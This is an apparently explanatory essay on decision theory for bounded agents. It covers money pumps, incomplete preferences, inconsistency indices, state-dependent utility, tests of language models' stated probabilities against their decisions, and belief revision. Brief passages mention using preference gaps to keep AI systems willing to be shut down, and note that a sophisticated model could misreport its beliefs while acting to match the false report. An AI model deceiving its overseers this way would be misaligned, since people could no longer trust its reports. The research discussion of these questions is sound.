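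He proposes that an agent with gaps never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the single-souring pump, an agent that has given up A will refuse A with a fee and keep B. The policy also defeats the four-offer pump. An agent that has declined B will not accept B with a fee, and one that has declined a 10-dollar fee will not accept a 20-dollar one. Declining the first offer can now lead only to A or B, so the agent has no reason to pay.

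The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. If it did, the agent would have reached a choice between an option worse than one it had turned down and another that was worse still. By transitivity, both would be worse than the option it had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would have avoided that choice. The policy doesn't help with cycles, because they violate transitivity. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, so Thornley could be right about gaps without undermining it.

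Several commenters objected to Thornley's title. One said that the theorems obviously exist and are about coherence, and that nobody serious had claimed they prove so much. Thornley answered that people can use the name as they like, as long as they don't draw conclusions the theorems don't support.

Other commenters argued that only behaviour counts, and that an agent which sticks to its past choices will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley replied that we can't judge behaviour until we know what the preferences are about. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of swaps. Once we know what it cares about, we can also use its behaviour to identify gaps in its preferences.

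Another objection, which matters more for bounded agents, is that an agent following the policy has to remember what it has turned down, and it might have better uses for that memory. But a different commenter pointed out that working out complete preferences over all possible trades also takes a lot of work, so a highly intelligent system might accept some gaps to save computation.

### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

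Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them in, because it could then do better by its own preferences. They model the agent as two people who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

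Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. The pair then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, this could leave John or David worse off. The contract can prevent that by making each concession binding only with a probability chosen so that they have anchovy as often as before. Overall, the only change is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

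The argument applies whenever one option is better than another and a third has a gap with both. Every gap fits that pattern, because slightly improving one of the two options doesn't settle the choice between them. However, the argument works only if John and David agree on which offers are likely, and if they are farsighted when they sign the contract but shortsighted when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge both problems.

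In a reply, Thornley blames the veto. An agent could instead rule out any sequence of trades that is worse than another available sequence, and choose freely among the rest. If it knew that it could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it would make at least the first trade without a contract, because keeping mushroom is worse than getting pepperoni. It might then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. If it didn't know about the second trade, it wouldn't know it was missing anything and would have no incentive to change its preferences.

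A farsighted designer might still fill in the gaps in a shortsighted agent's preferences, but Thornley shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose that half the time, choosing A means missing a better version of A, and the other half, choosing B means missing a better version of B. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses the better version with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This is 0.5 whatever p is, so making the agent always choose A gains nothing.

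Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley replied that an agent can assign probabilities to future offers and treat each choice as a lottery. If so, the pizza example shows that the veto is a bad way to handle gaps, not that gaps themselves are bad.

### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a general rule for agents with gaps and proves that it protects them. It builds on a rule called strong maximality, which Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had proposed for single choices. Whenever the agent has to choose, it does the following:

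1. List the plans it can still carry out.
2. Cross out any plan that is worse than another on the list.
3. Cross out any plan that it finds exactly as good as one already crossed out, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Cross out any plan that was worse than an alternative it had earlier.
5. Pick any of the plans that remain.

In the single-souring pump, the agent starts with three plans. It can keep A, swap to B and stop, or swap to B and then pay a fee to swap back to A. The third plan is worse than keeping A, so step 2 removes it. If the agent swaps to B, it then has to choose between keeping B and paying the fee to return to A. Step 2 no longer removes the option of returning to A, because having A without the fee is no longer possible, but step 4 does.

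Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. The proofs allow for uncertain events and require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Step 4 never overrides a preference, because it only narrows the choice among plans that the agent doesn't rank against each other.

Step 4 violates separability because it makes the agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that this approach would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it. He objects, however, that an agent with no preference either way can abandon the plan without being irrational. But a designer only needs the agent to keep to the plan, whether or not abandoning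 it would be irrational.

Wentworth raised a different worry, that the rule just completes the agent's preferences at the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it preferred that plan's result. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay, and next time it might choose the water. Petersen also proves that if no new options appear, the agent's choices among unranked options stay as free as they were. Options it had never considered can remove some of this freedom, but not all of it.

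Wentworth was concerned with proposals that use preference gaps to keep AI systems willing to be shut down, and for those it matters how the agent behaves after it has picked a plan. Petersen's result is a good answer to the narrower claim that gaps must lead to dominated choices, though the agent still has to spend effort looking ahead and remembering.

### How large is a preference inconsistency?

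The loss from a money pump is a poor guide to how inconsistent an agent is, because the broker can repeat the cycle of trades as often as they like. Economists measure degrees of inconsistency using records of what people buy and at what prices. If a buyer chooses one bundle of goods when another was affordable, this suggests that they find the first at least as good. If the other was also cheaper, it suggests that they strictly prefer the first, assuming that more is always better. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function that increases with quantity fits such a record if and only if these revealed preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

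Suppose the purchasing agent buys bolts and rivets. In week 1, a box of bolts costs 2 dollars and a box of rivets costs 1 dollar. In week 2, the prices are swapped.

| Week | Cost of 4 bolts and 2 rivets (bundle 1) | Cost of 2 bolts and 5 rivets (bundle 2) | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $9 | Bundle 1 |
| 2 | $8 | $12 | Bundle 2 |

Each week the agent buys the more expensive bundle, so its purchases reveal a cycle. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the cycle is. To calculate it, we assume the agent prefers what it bought only to bundles that cost less than a chosen fraction of what it spent. The index is the highest fraction that produces no cycle. In week 1, bundle 2 cost 90% of what the agent spent, so at a fraction of 0.9 that week reveals no preference and the cycle disappears. The index is therefore 0.9, where 1 is perfect consistency.

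The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much a trader could gain from the cycle. If these prices kept recurring, a trader could buy bundle 2 in week 1 for 9 dollars and sell it to the agent in week 2 for 12. The trader could also buy bundle 1 in week 2 for 8 dollars and sell it to the agent for 10 when the first week's prices returned. The trader would make 5 dollars on sales of 22, which gives an index of about 0.23. The efficiency index is milder because it depends only on the easiest link to break, whereas the money pump index adds up the gains from every link in the cycle.

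Both measures can count a gap as a cycle. If the agent's preferences had a wide enough gap between the two bundles, it could have picked one arbitrarily each week without preferring either. Checking whether a record of choices fits some complete ranking is fairly easy, but *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that the same check for incomplete preferences is computationally hard.

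Inconsistent preferences therefore come in degrees, as incoherent credences do. But an agent with incoherent credences can always move to coherent ones that are more accurate whatever happens, while no repair of the supplier cycle is guaranteed to be a similar improvement.

The agent can break the cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Suppose it reverses its preference for A over B, so that it ranks B first, then C, then A. If the broker again asks for 1 dollar upfront to keep A, the agent declines and ends up with B. By its original preferences, B is worse than A at a cost of 1 dollar, so it would have been better off being pumped. Either of the other two reversals would have worked better here, leaving it with A for free or with C, but each goes wrong in the same way from a different starting supplier. The agent's old and new credences can both be checked against whether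 the shipment is late, but there is no such common standard for its old and new rankings, at least in a theory that takes preferences as given.

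## Can behaviour show whether beliefs or preferences are at fault?

Behaviour can show that an agent is inconsistent, but it often can't show whether the fault is in its beliefs or its preferences, because different combinations of the two lead to the same choices. Separating them requires assumptions about how the agent chooses, or evidence other than its behaviour.

### Two explanations for one choice

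Suppose the purchasing agent is indifferent between getting 1 dollar if its shipment is late and getting 1 dollar if it is on time. It may have credence 0.5 in each and value money equally in both cases. Or it may have credence 0.25 in "late" and value money three times as much when the shipment is late, perhaps because it would need cash for an emergency courier. If a dollar has a utility of 3 when the shipment is late and 1 when it is on time, both offers have an expected utility of 0.75 (0.25 × 3 and 0.75 × 1).

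Watching the agent make more choices doesn't help. Its choices depend only on its credence in each state of the world multiplied by the utility of what it would get in that state, so a lower credence and a higher utility can cancel out. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the general result. Let μ(s) be the agent's credence in state s. Pick any other credences μ′(s), as long as none of them is 0, and multiply the agent's utilities in each state by

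μ(s) / μ′(s).

An agent with the new credences and the new utilities makes exactly the same choices as the old one. Its credence in "late" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the value of money when the shipment is late has to double to offset the change. Its credence in "on time" rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the value of money when the shipment is on time has to fall by a third. These two adjustments give the ratio of three to one.

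### Deriving credences from preferences

Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage both derived credences from preferences, so they had to rule out this kind of trade-off. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains that Ramsey began with "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth makes no difference to what the agent wants. For example, if an agent prefers prize A to prize B but doesn't care whether a coin toss gives it A on heads and B on tails or the other way round, its credence in heads is 0.5. Gambles on the coin can then be used to assign utilities to other prizes, much as the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam was used to assign one to Bangkok.

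Once the prizes have utilities, we can use them to measure the agent's other credences. Suppose A has utility 1, B has 0, and C has 0.25. If the agent is indifferent between C and a gamble that pays A if the shipment is late and B otherwise, its credence in "late" is 0.25. But this step works only if each prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the shipment is late.

Savage inferred that an agent considers one event more likely than another if it would rather stake a prize on the first. His fourth postulate requires the agent to choose the same event whatever the size of the prize. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) argues that the measurement needs this condition but rationality doesn't require it, using a case that Robert Aumann first put to Savage in a letter.

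Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two are equally likely. If she dies, he will become more cautious about money, so that x dollars will have a utility of √x instead of x. He can bet on her death, or he can bet that she survives and an unrelated event happens, a combination he gives a probability of 0.1. With a prize of 100 dollars, the bet on the combination has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the combination. With a prize of 9 dollars, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death.

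Mr Smith's credences and preferences are coherent, but his bets make it look as if he thinks the combination is both more likely and less likely than his wife's death. This happens because his utility for money depends on the state of the world, which economists call state-dependent utility.

State-dependent utility can also mislead an observer without any sign of inconsistency. Baccelli imagines an expert who is sure that a candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that money would then be worthless to her. She wouldn't pay anything for a bet on him, so an observer would infer from her bets that she thinks he has no chance. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

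One possible solution is to ask what the agent would choose if its beliefs were different. Would the purchasing agent still be indifferent between the two offers if it knew that the shipment had exactly an even chance of being late? If money is worth three times as much to it when the shipment is late, it would want 3 dollars for "on time" to match 1 dollar for "late", which would reveal the ratio. But nobody can observe that choice while the agent believes something else. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices. Baccelli also rejects the view, held by many economists, that a solution is possible only if the agent can influence which state comes about.

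Tsakas instead keeps to ordinary choices and adds a second uncertain event. Suppose the carrier tosses a fair coin to choose between a fast route and a slow one, and the agent cares whether the shipment is late but not which route it took. We offer the agent some bets on the route that count only if the shipment is late, and others that count only if it is on time. Each bet compares amounts of money within one state, so the value of money in that state doesn't affect the credence we infer. Suppose the agent's bets show a credence in "slow route" of 0.8 if the shipment is late and 0.4 if it is on time. If its credence in "late" is p, its overall credence in the slow route is 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p). This must equal 0.5 because the agent knows the coin is fair, so p is 0.25.

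The method still assumes something about the agent's preferences, but it is more plausible that a buyer is indifferent to the route than to the delay. It also assumes that the agent's credences are coherent, so it can show what a coherent agent believes but is much less useful for finding the fault in an incoherent one.

### Are there two things to repair?

State-dependent utility can't justify every odd pattern of bets. An agent with credence 0.25 in "late" that values money three times as much in that state will pay 50 cents for each ticket, and the two prices still add up to a dollar. The original purchasing agent pays 1.10 dollars for the pair, which returns exactly one dollar in either state, so it overpays however much it values money in each. This shows that something is wrong, but leaves open whether the fault is in the agent's credences or in its preferences between bets.

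For Ramsey, inconsistent beliefs and inconsistent preferences may be the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that credences which break the laws of probability are inconsistent because they violate "the laws of preference between options". On this reading, a Dutch book exposes inconsistent preferences over bets. Ramsey went further in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. If he was right, lowering the credence in "on time" from 0.7 to 0.6 is the same as lowering the price the agent will pay for a ticket, and it makes no sense to ask which to repair first.

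The philosopher Brad Armendt describes the fault as a divided mind that values the same option in two ways. That fits the purchasing agent, but not every incoherent agent. Someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they haven't heard that it has been proved, may still give every option a single value. Preferences can also be inconsistent where no credences are involved. The purchasing agent's ranking of its suppliers would still be circular if it knew everything about them.

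A stronger reply is that we can assess beliefs by more than the choices they lead to. Suppose the carrier's records show that a quarter of similar shipments arrive late. An agent with credence 0.25 in "late" fits the evidence and an agent with credence 0.5 doesn't, even though the two bet alike. But the records can't show that valuing money three times as much during a delay is a mistake. According to the encyclopedia, we can also tell when ordinary beliefs contradict each other without looking at what anyone does.

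We can also ask an agent what it believes, or look inside it. Researchers have trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to distinguish true claims from false ones. But Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that many of these methods learn from labelled examples. The labels add outside information, so it is hard to be sure that a probe has found the model's own beliefs.

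None of these sources is decisive by itself, since an agent can lie and evidence can be limited. But together they can favour one explanation of a choice over another, which is enough to make it meaningful to ask whether an agent should repair its beliefs or its preferences first.

### A joint test

An agent can pass every test of its credences and every test of its preferences and still fail to combine the two. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test for this in 2015, and Andrews proposes applying it to language models. Several times, at different ticket prices, the agent divides a budget between tickets that pay 1 dollar if the shipment is late and tickets that pay 1 dollar if it is on time. The agent passes if one set of credences and one utility function for money could explain all its purchases. The utility function must be concave, meaning that each extra dollar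 is worth no more than the last.

Here are two rounds of purchases, with no new information about the shipment in between.

| Round | Price of a "late" ticket | Price of an "on time" ticket | "Late" tickets bought | "On time" tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 cents | 60 cents | 80 | 120 |

In round 1, the agent will have more money if the shipment is late than if it is on time, so an extra dollar is worth no more to it if the shipment is late. It would therefore buy this many "late" tickets at 60 cents only if its credence in "late" were at least 0.6. By the same reasoning, it would make its round 2 purchases only if its credence in "on time" were at least 0.6, and its credence in "late" therefore 0.4 or less, so no single credence fits both rounds.

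A test of preferences alone would find no fault. The agent spent 48 dollars in round 1, when the tickets it bought in round 2 would have cost 96, so it never turned those tickets down, and its purchases contain no cycle. If asked, it might also report coherent credences of 0.4 and 0.6. The fault appears only when we try to explain the purchases with credences and utilities together.

The general condition applies to chains of comparisons between a larger payoff and a smaller one. A chain is admissible if every state and every round appears as often on the larger side as on the smaller side. For each comparison, we divide the price of the ticket with the larger payoff by the price of the other ticket, then multiply these ratios across the chain. If the agent maximizes expected utility, its credences cancel out of the product, and concavity keeps the product at or below 1. In this example,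 the product is (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 2.25. Echenique and Saito proved that the product is at most 1 for every admissible chain if and only if some nonzero credences and some increasing concave utility function explain the purchases.

Andrews turns the test into a score. He ignores any comparison in which the smaller payoff is at least a fraction e of the larger one, and finds the highest e at which the violations disappear. In round 2, the agent bought 80 tickets of one kind and 120 of the other, so the violation disappears when e is 80/120, or about 0.67. The penalty is 1 minus this number, or about 0.33. He suggests giving a model many invented problems of this kind, keeping it in one role throughout each batch and varying the wording, so that a model whose choices change with the wording is also penalised. In August 2026 he wrote that nobody seemed to have run such a test on a language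 model.

Echenique and Saito also have a version of their test for agents with state-dependent utility, and the purchases in the table pass it. For example, the value of each extra dollar might fall quickly when the shipment is late and slowly when it is on time. But if we allow this, Tsakas's result implies that the purchases are compatible with any credence in "late" between 0 and 1. A developer therefore has to choose between a strict test, which may penalize an agent for reasonable preferences, and a lenient one, which cannot reveal what the agent believes.

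### Goals and errors

Both versions of the test assume that the agent chooses whatever is best by its own credences and utilities, but real agents make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. False beliefs, biases and poor reasoning all belong to the planner. If we allow for mistakes of any kind, even an observer who knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation couldn't recover the reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces the same behaviour.

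It is natural to look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a given planner and reward function, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the case of the purchasing agent, they are that:

- it wants nothing, and would behave the same way whatever it wanted;
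- it wants to do exactly what it does, and never makes a mistake;
- it wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always gets it wrong.

Any sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour has an opposite that is about equally simple. If the agent wants to keep the factory running and is fairly good at it, its behaviour also fits an agent that wants to stop the factory but makes mistakes that lead it to the same actions.

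They argue less formally that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these buyers would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs require a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that an observer needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour can't supply them. People make such assumptions about each other and share many of them, so they often agree about who wants what.

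Behaviour can reveal a good deal about an agent's beliefs and preferences if we make a few explicit assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) present a program that infers beliefs, preferences and biases together. It assumes that the agent roughly maximizes expected utility, but may have false beliefs and may overvalue immediate rewards. An agent that overvalues immediate rewards might take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30.

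In one example, a walker sets off towards a vegetarian café but ends up in a donut shop on the way, although there was a closer branch of the same shop. The walker may have given in to temptation, may not have known that the closer branch was open, or may prefer the donuts at the second branch. The program gave some weight to each explanation, as did 31 people who wrote their own, and both gave more weight to preferences and false beliefs than to temptation.

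In another example, a walker chose donuts twice and the vegetarian café once, taking a long detour to avoid the donut shop. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. Without the assumption about temptation, the program inferred a preference for donuts. But the people were split almost evenly, and because the walkers were invented, nobody could check which answer was right. The agreement suggests that the program's assumptions about people match ours, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann would expect of a successful program.

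Some mistakes also fade as an agent gains experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who tries to infer the goals of an agent that is still learning how to achieve them. They prove that some inference methods come with guarantees and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### Stated probabilities and choices in language models

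Asking people for a probability can influence the choice they make next. A researcher can avoid this with a language model by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and can repeat both as many times as necessary.

Yamin and colleagues did this with four models: GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used 200 cases from each of four medical tasks and repeated each case five times. The models estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. Separately, they diagnosed the condition as present or absent, or declined to diagnose.

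The researchers tested two conditions that should hold however a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. First, once we know the model's stated probability, its diagnosis shouldn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. If it does, the model's choices contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards diagnoses that are better when the patient is ill.

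All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test, most of them narrowly. Knowing the diagnosis reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the other models. On the other test, nine combinations clearly shifted in the right direction, six gave results too weak to confirm a shift, and one, Llama on the task about children with fever, failed outright.

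Yamin and colleagues also compared the stated probabilities with each other. A model's probability of illness should equal the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in each group. The models often violated this rule, and those that did well on the tests of choices didn't necessarily do well on this one. Making a model's credences coherent therefore may not make them match its decisions. Passing all the tests wouldn't prove that a model is honest, because a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and make choices that fit the false report.

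In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. They estimated the model's underlying degree of belief in each case as one number, based on some of its answers rather than any single one, and used that number to predict the rest of its answers.

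For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities were a poorer guide to their decisions.

Twelve of the decisions were the same four problems in three wordings. For example, a model might be told that it should act if the probability is above 20%, that a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. An agent that maximizes its expected score should act in the same cases each time. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was worded as a bet, while the strongest models showed little difference. Since one degree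 of belief still helped explain the weaker models' answers in all three wordings, the fault seems to lie in how they turn beliefs into decisions. But as Smolin and Wilder note, reluctance to bet could also be risk aversion, which is a preference and may not be a fault.

A model can also reach different beliefs about the same case on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A probability from one conversation can therefore disagree with a decision from another even if the model was consistent within each. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations, so some of the extra information they found in the diagnoses may have come from differences between conversations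 rather than from information the model had but left out of its stated probability.

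## How can a bounded agent repair its beliefs?

A bounded agent can repair its beliefs a few at a time and keep learning and acting while the rest are still inconsistent. There are usually several possible repairs, and logic alone rarely determines which one to make.

### Yes-or-no beliefs

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after their initials, in 1985. It leaves out credences, so an agent either believes a statement or doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which contains every logical consequence of its members. No real agent has worked out all those consequences, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that the set contains what the agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually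 believes.

A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion adds a statement and its consequences, and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a statement, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what is left.
- Revision adds a statement and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Revision combines the other two operations. To revise a belief set K by a statement p, the agent contracts by "not p" and then expands by p. This rule is the Levi identity:

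K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose the purchasing agent believes that its shipment left on Monday, and that if it left on Monday, it will be on time. The agent therefore believes that the shipment will be on time. Then the carrier reports that it will be late. The agent can't just drop its belief that the shipment will be on time, because that would still follow from its other two beliefs. It also has to give up at least one of those before it accepts the carrier's report.

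AGM requires the agent to give up no more than it has to. The agent considers the largest subsets of its belief set that don't imply the unwanted statement. It keeps the best one or, if several tie for best, only the beliefs they share.

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are for explaining things and making decisions. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. A law of nature is usually more entrenched than a single fact because it explains more. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent would usually keep its rule about Monday departures because it can use the rule again. It would conclude that this shipment didn't leave on Monday.

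Gärdenfors's conditions imply that the entrenchment ranking AGM uses to repair beliefs is complete and transitive, so it has no gaps or cycles. A bounded agent may find such a ranking as hard to produce for its beliefs as for its suppliers. AGM also requires the agent to accept every new statement it revises its beliefs with, which is a bad policy for an agent that reads unreliable reports. Some later theories let the agent reject new information.

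### Starting from a contradiction

AGM describes how to keep consistent beliefs consistent, but it is little help to an agent whose beliefs already contradict each other, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose the agent believes both that the shipment will be late and that it won't. The first belief implies that the shipment will be late or the factory is on the Moon. Together with the second, this implies that the factory is on the Moon. The same reasoning works for any other statement, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every statement in the language. AGM therefore can't distinguish an agent that has made one mistake from an agent that is wrong about everything.

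The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a version of the theory that uses belief bases. A belief base lists the statements that the agent holds in their own right, not those it merely infers from them. Two inconsistent bases can therefore differ, and the agent can repair one by removing statements until the contradiction no longer follows.

Suppose the purchasing agent's base contains these beliefs:

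- p: the shipment left on Monday.
- If p then q: if it left on Monday, it will be on time.
- Not q: it will not be on time.

Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. There are therefore three minimal repairs, each of which removes one belief.

| Belief removed | What follows from the other two | Does the agent need backup stock? |
|---|---|---|
| p | The shipment didn't leave on Monday and will be late | Yes |
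| If p then q | It left on Monday and will be late | Yes |
| Not q | It left on Monday and will be on time | No |

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer any of the three repairs, but evidence can. If the warehouse has a signed departure record and the tracking page shows that the truck has broken down, the agent should drop the rule, even though rules are usually more entrenched than single facts. If the agent instead finds that the carrier's report was about a different shipment, it should drop "not q".

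The agent may not need to find the mistake. If it is sure that the shipment will be late but can't tell which of the other two beliefs is wrong, it can drop both and keep "not q". That belief is enough for it to decide to buy backup stock. But it also loses a belief that may be true.

Bases also avoid a strange consequence of AGM called recovery, in which an agent that gives up a belief and later regains it also regains everything else it lost with it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she had a child. Under AGM, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, because the original belief set also contained the statement "if she had a child, she had a son and a daughter", which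 survives the contraction. A base wouldn't contain that statement, because the reader never held it in its own right.

The drawback of bases is that the result depends on how the agent stores its beliefs. If it stores "she had a son" and "she had a daughter" separately, it can give up one and keep the other, but if it stores them as a single statement, it has to give up both.

### Learning with incoherent credences

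Conditionalization, the usual rule for updating credences, is defined only for agents whose credences are coherent. An incoherent agent could repair all its credences before it learns anything, but De Bona and Staffel argue that it can also update sensibly without doing so. They describe two agents, Jane and Clara, who have the same incoherent credences. We can take these to be about a shipment:

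| Statement | Credence |
|---|---|
| It will be late because of customs | 0.4 |
| It will be late for some other reason | 0.4 |
| It will be late | 0.9 |
| It will be on time | 0.1 |

The first two credences should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.8, which exposes both agents to a sure loss of 10 cents.

Jane plans to have credence 0.5 that customs caused the delay if she learns that the shipment is late. Clara plans to have credence 0.3 in customs and 0.7 in some other cause if she learns the same thing. Both plans lead to coherent credences, but Jane's seems to fit her current credences better, since she considers the two causes equally likely.

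Clara's plan also exposes her to a larger loss. A bettor buys a ticket from her on "late for some other reason" for 40 cents and sells her seven tenths of a ticket on "late" for 63 cents, which leaves the bettor 23 cents ahead. If the shipment is on time, neither ticket pays and the bettor keeps the 23 cents. If it is late, the bettor pays Clara 70 cents and then buys a ticket on "customs" from her for 30 cents. One of the bettor's two tickets then pays a dollar, which covers both amounts, so the bettor again gains 23 cents. With stakes of at most 1 dollar on each bet, Clara's plan adds 13 cents to her sure loss and Jane's adds nothing.

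De Bona and Staffel say that an agent satisfies tolerant conditionalization if its plans for updating add nothing to the sure loss it already faces. An agent can always make such plans by taking any of the coherent credences nearest to its own and planning to update as someone with those credences would. Here, the nearest coherent credences leave "late" at 0.9 and share an extra 0.1 between the two causes, so any planned credence in customs from 4/9 to 5/9 satisfies tolerant conditionalization.

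They describe this as an advantage of some plans, not a requirement. An agent that discovers the source of its incoherence should fix the source instead. If Clara realized that she had guessed both 0.4s, and records showed that customs caused 30% of late shipments, her plan would be better than Jane's. Tolerant conditionalization also provides a standard for judging updates but no procedure for finding them. When many statements are logically connected, finding the nearest coherent credences can take a lot of computation.

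Luck can also decide which of two agents ends up more coherent, as in Babic's coin example. One agent's credences about the coin's bias add up to π instead of 1, and the other's add up to infinity. Each agent updates by multiplying its credence in each possible bias by the probability of the observed result given that bias. The first agent's total falls to π/2 whichever way the coin lands. The second agent's total stays infinite after one result but becomes exactly 1 after the other, which makes it perfectly coherent.

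Neither agent ends up further from coherence than it was before, so the example shows only that luck can change their ranking. The first agent could also make itself coherent after every toss by dividing its credences by their total. Babic replies that this removes the incoherence De Bona and Staffel want to measure, and that the total can be difficult to calculate. He also notes that the agent draws the same conclusions about the coin with or without this step. A bounded agent could therefore postpone the division until it needs an actual probability, for example to set a price.

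### Checking a few beliefs at a time

Checking whether a large set of credences is coherent is NP-complete, as explained earlier, but checking small groups of them is much easier. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on results from the 1980s and 1990s to describe a series of increasingly strict tests. In each test, a bettor can combine bets on only a fixed number of statements. The time each test takes grows as a fixed power of the total number of statements. With 1,000 statements, there are about 166 million groups of three, and each group has at most eight combinations of true and false. A computer can check all of these, but not the 2^1000 combinations for the whole set.

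An agent that checks its beliefs in small groups can miss a serious inconsistency. Suppose three shipments will each arrive on either Monday or Tuesday. For each pair of shipments, the agent has credence 0.9 that the two will arrive on different days. Any two of these credences are coherent together, so the agent would find nothing wrong if it checked them two at a time. But at most two of the three pairs can arrive on different days, so the credences should add up to no more than 2, and they add up to 2.7. The agent would find the problem if it checked all three together.

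Partial repairs are still worthwhile. Dragonevskiy extends the accuracy argument for coherence to show that moving to the nearest credences that pass a partial test improves the Brier score, whichever statements turn out to be true. The same proof applies when the agent repairs a single group of statements. Repairing one group can disturb another that shares a statement with it, but the agent's total score improves at each step, so it can stop whenever it runs out of time without having lost accuracy.

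Small remaining errors also do limited damage to later reasoning. Suppose an agent starts from a statement with credence 0.99 and draws a chain of ten inferences, each using one further premise with credence 0.99. If its credences are coherent, its credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.89. Now suppose its credence at each step can be up to 0.005 lower than coherence allows. Dragonevskiy's result implies that these errors at most add up, so its credence in the conclusion must still be at least 0.84.

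### Coherence against efficient bettors

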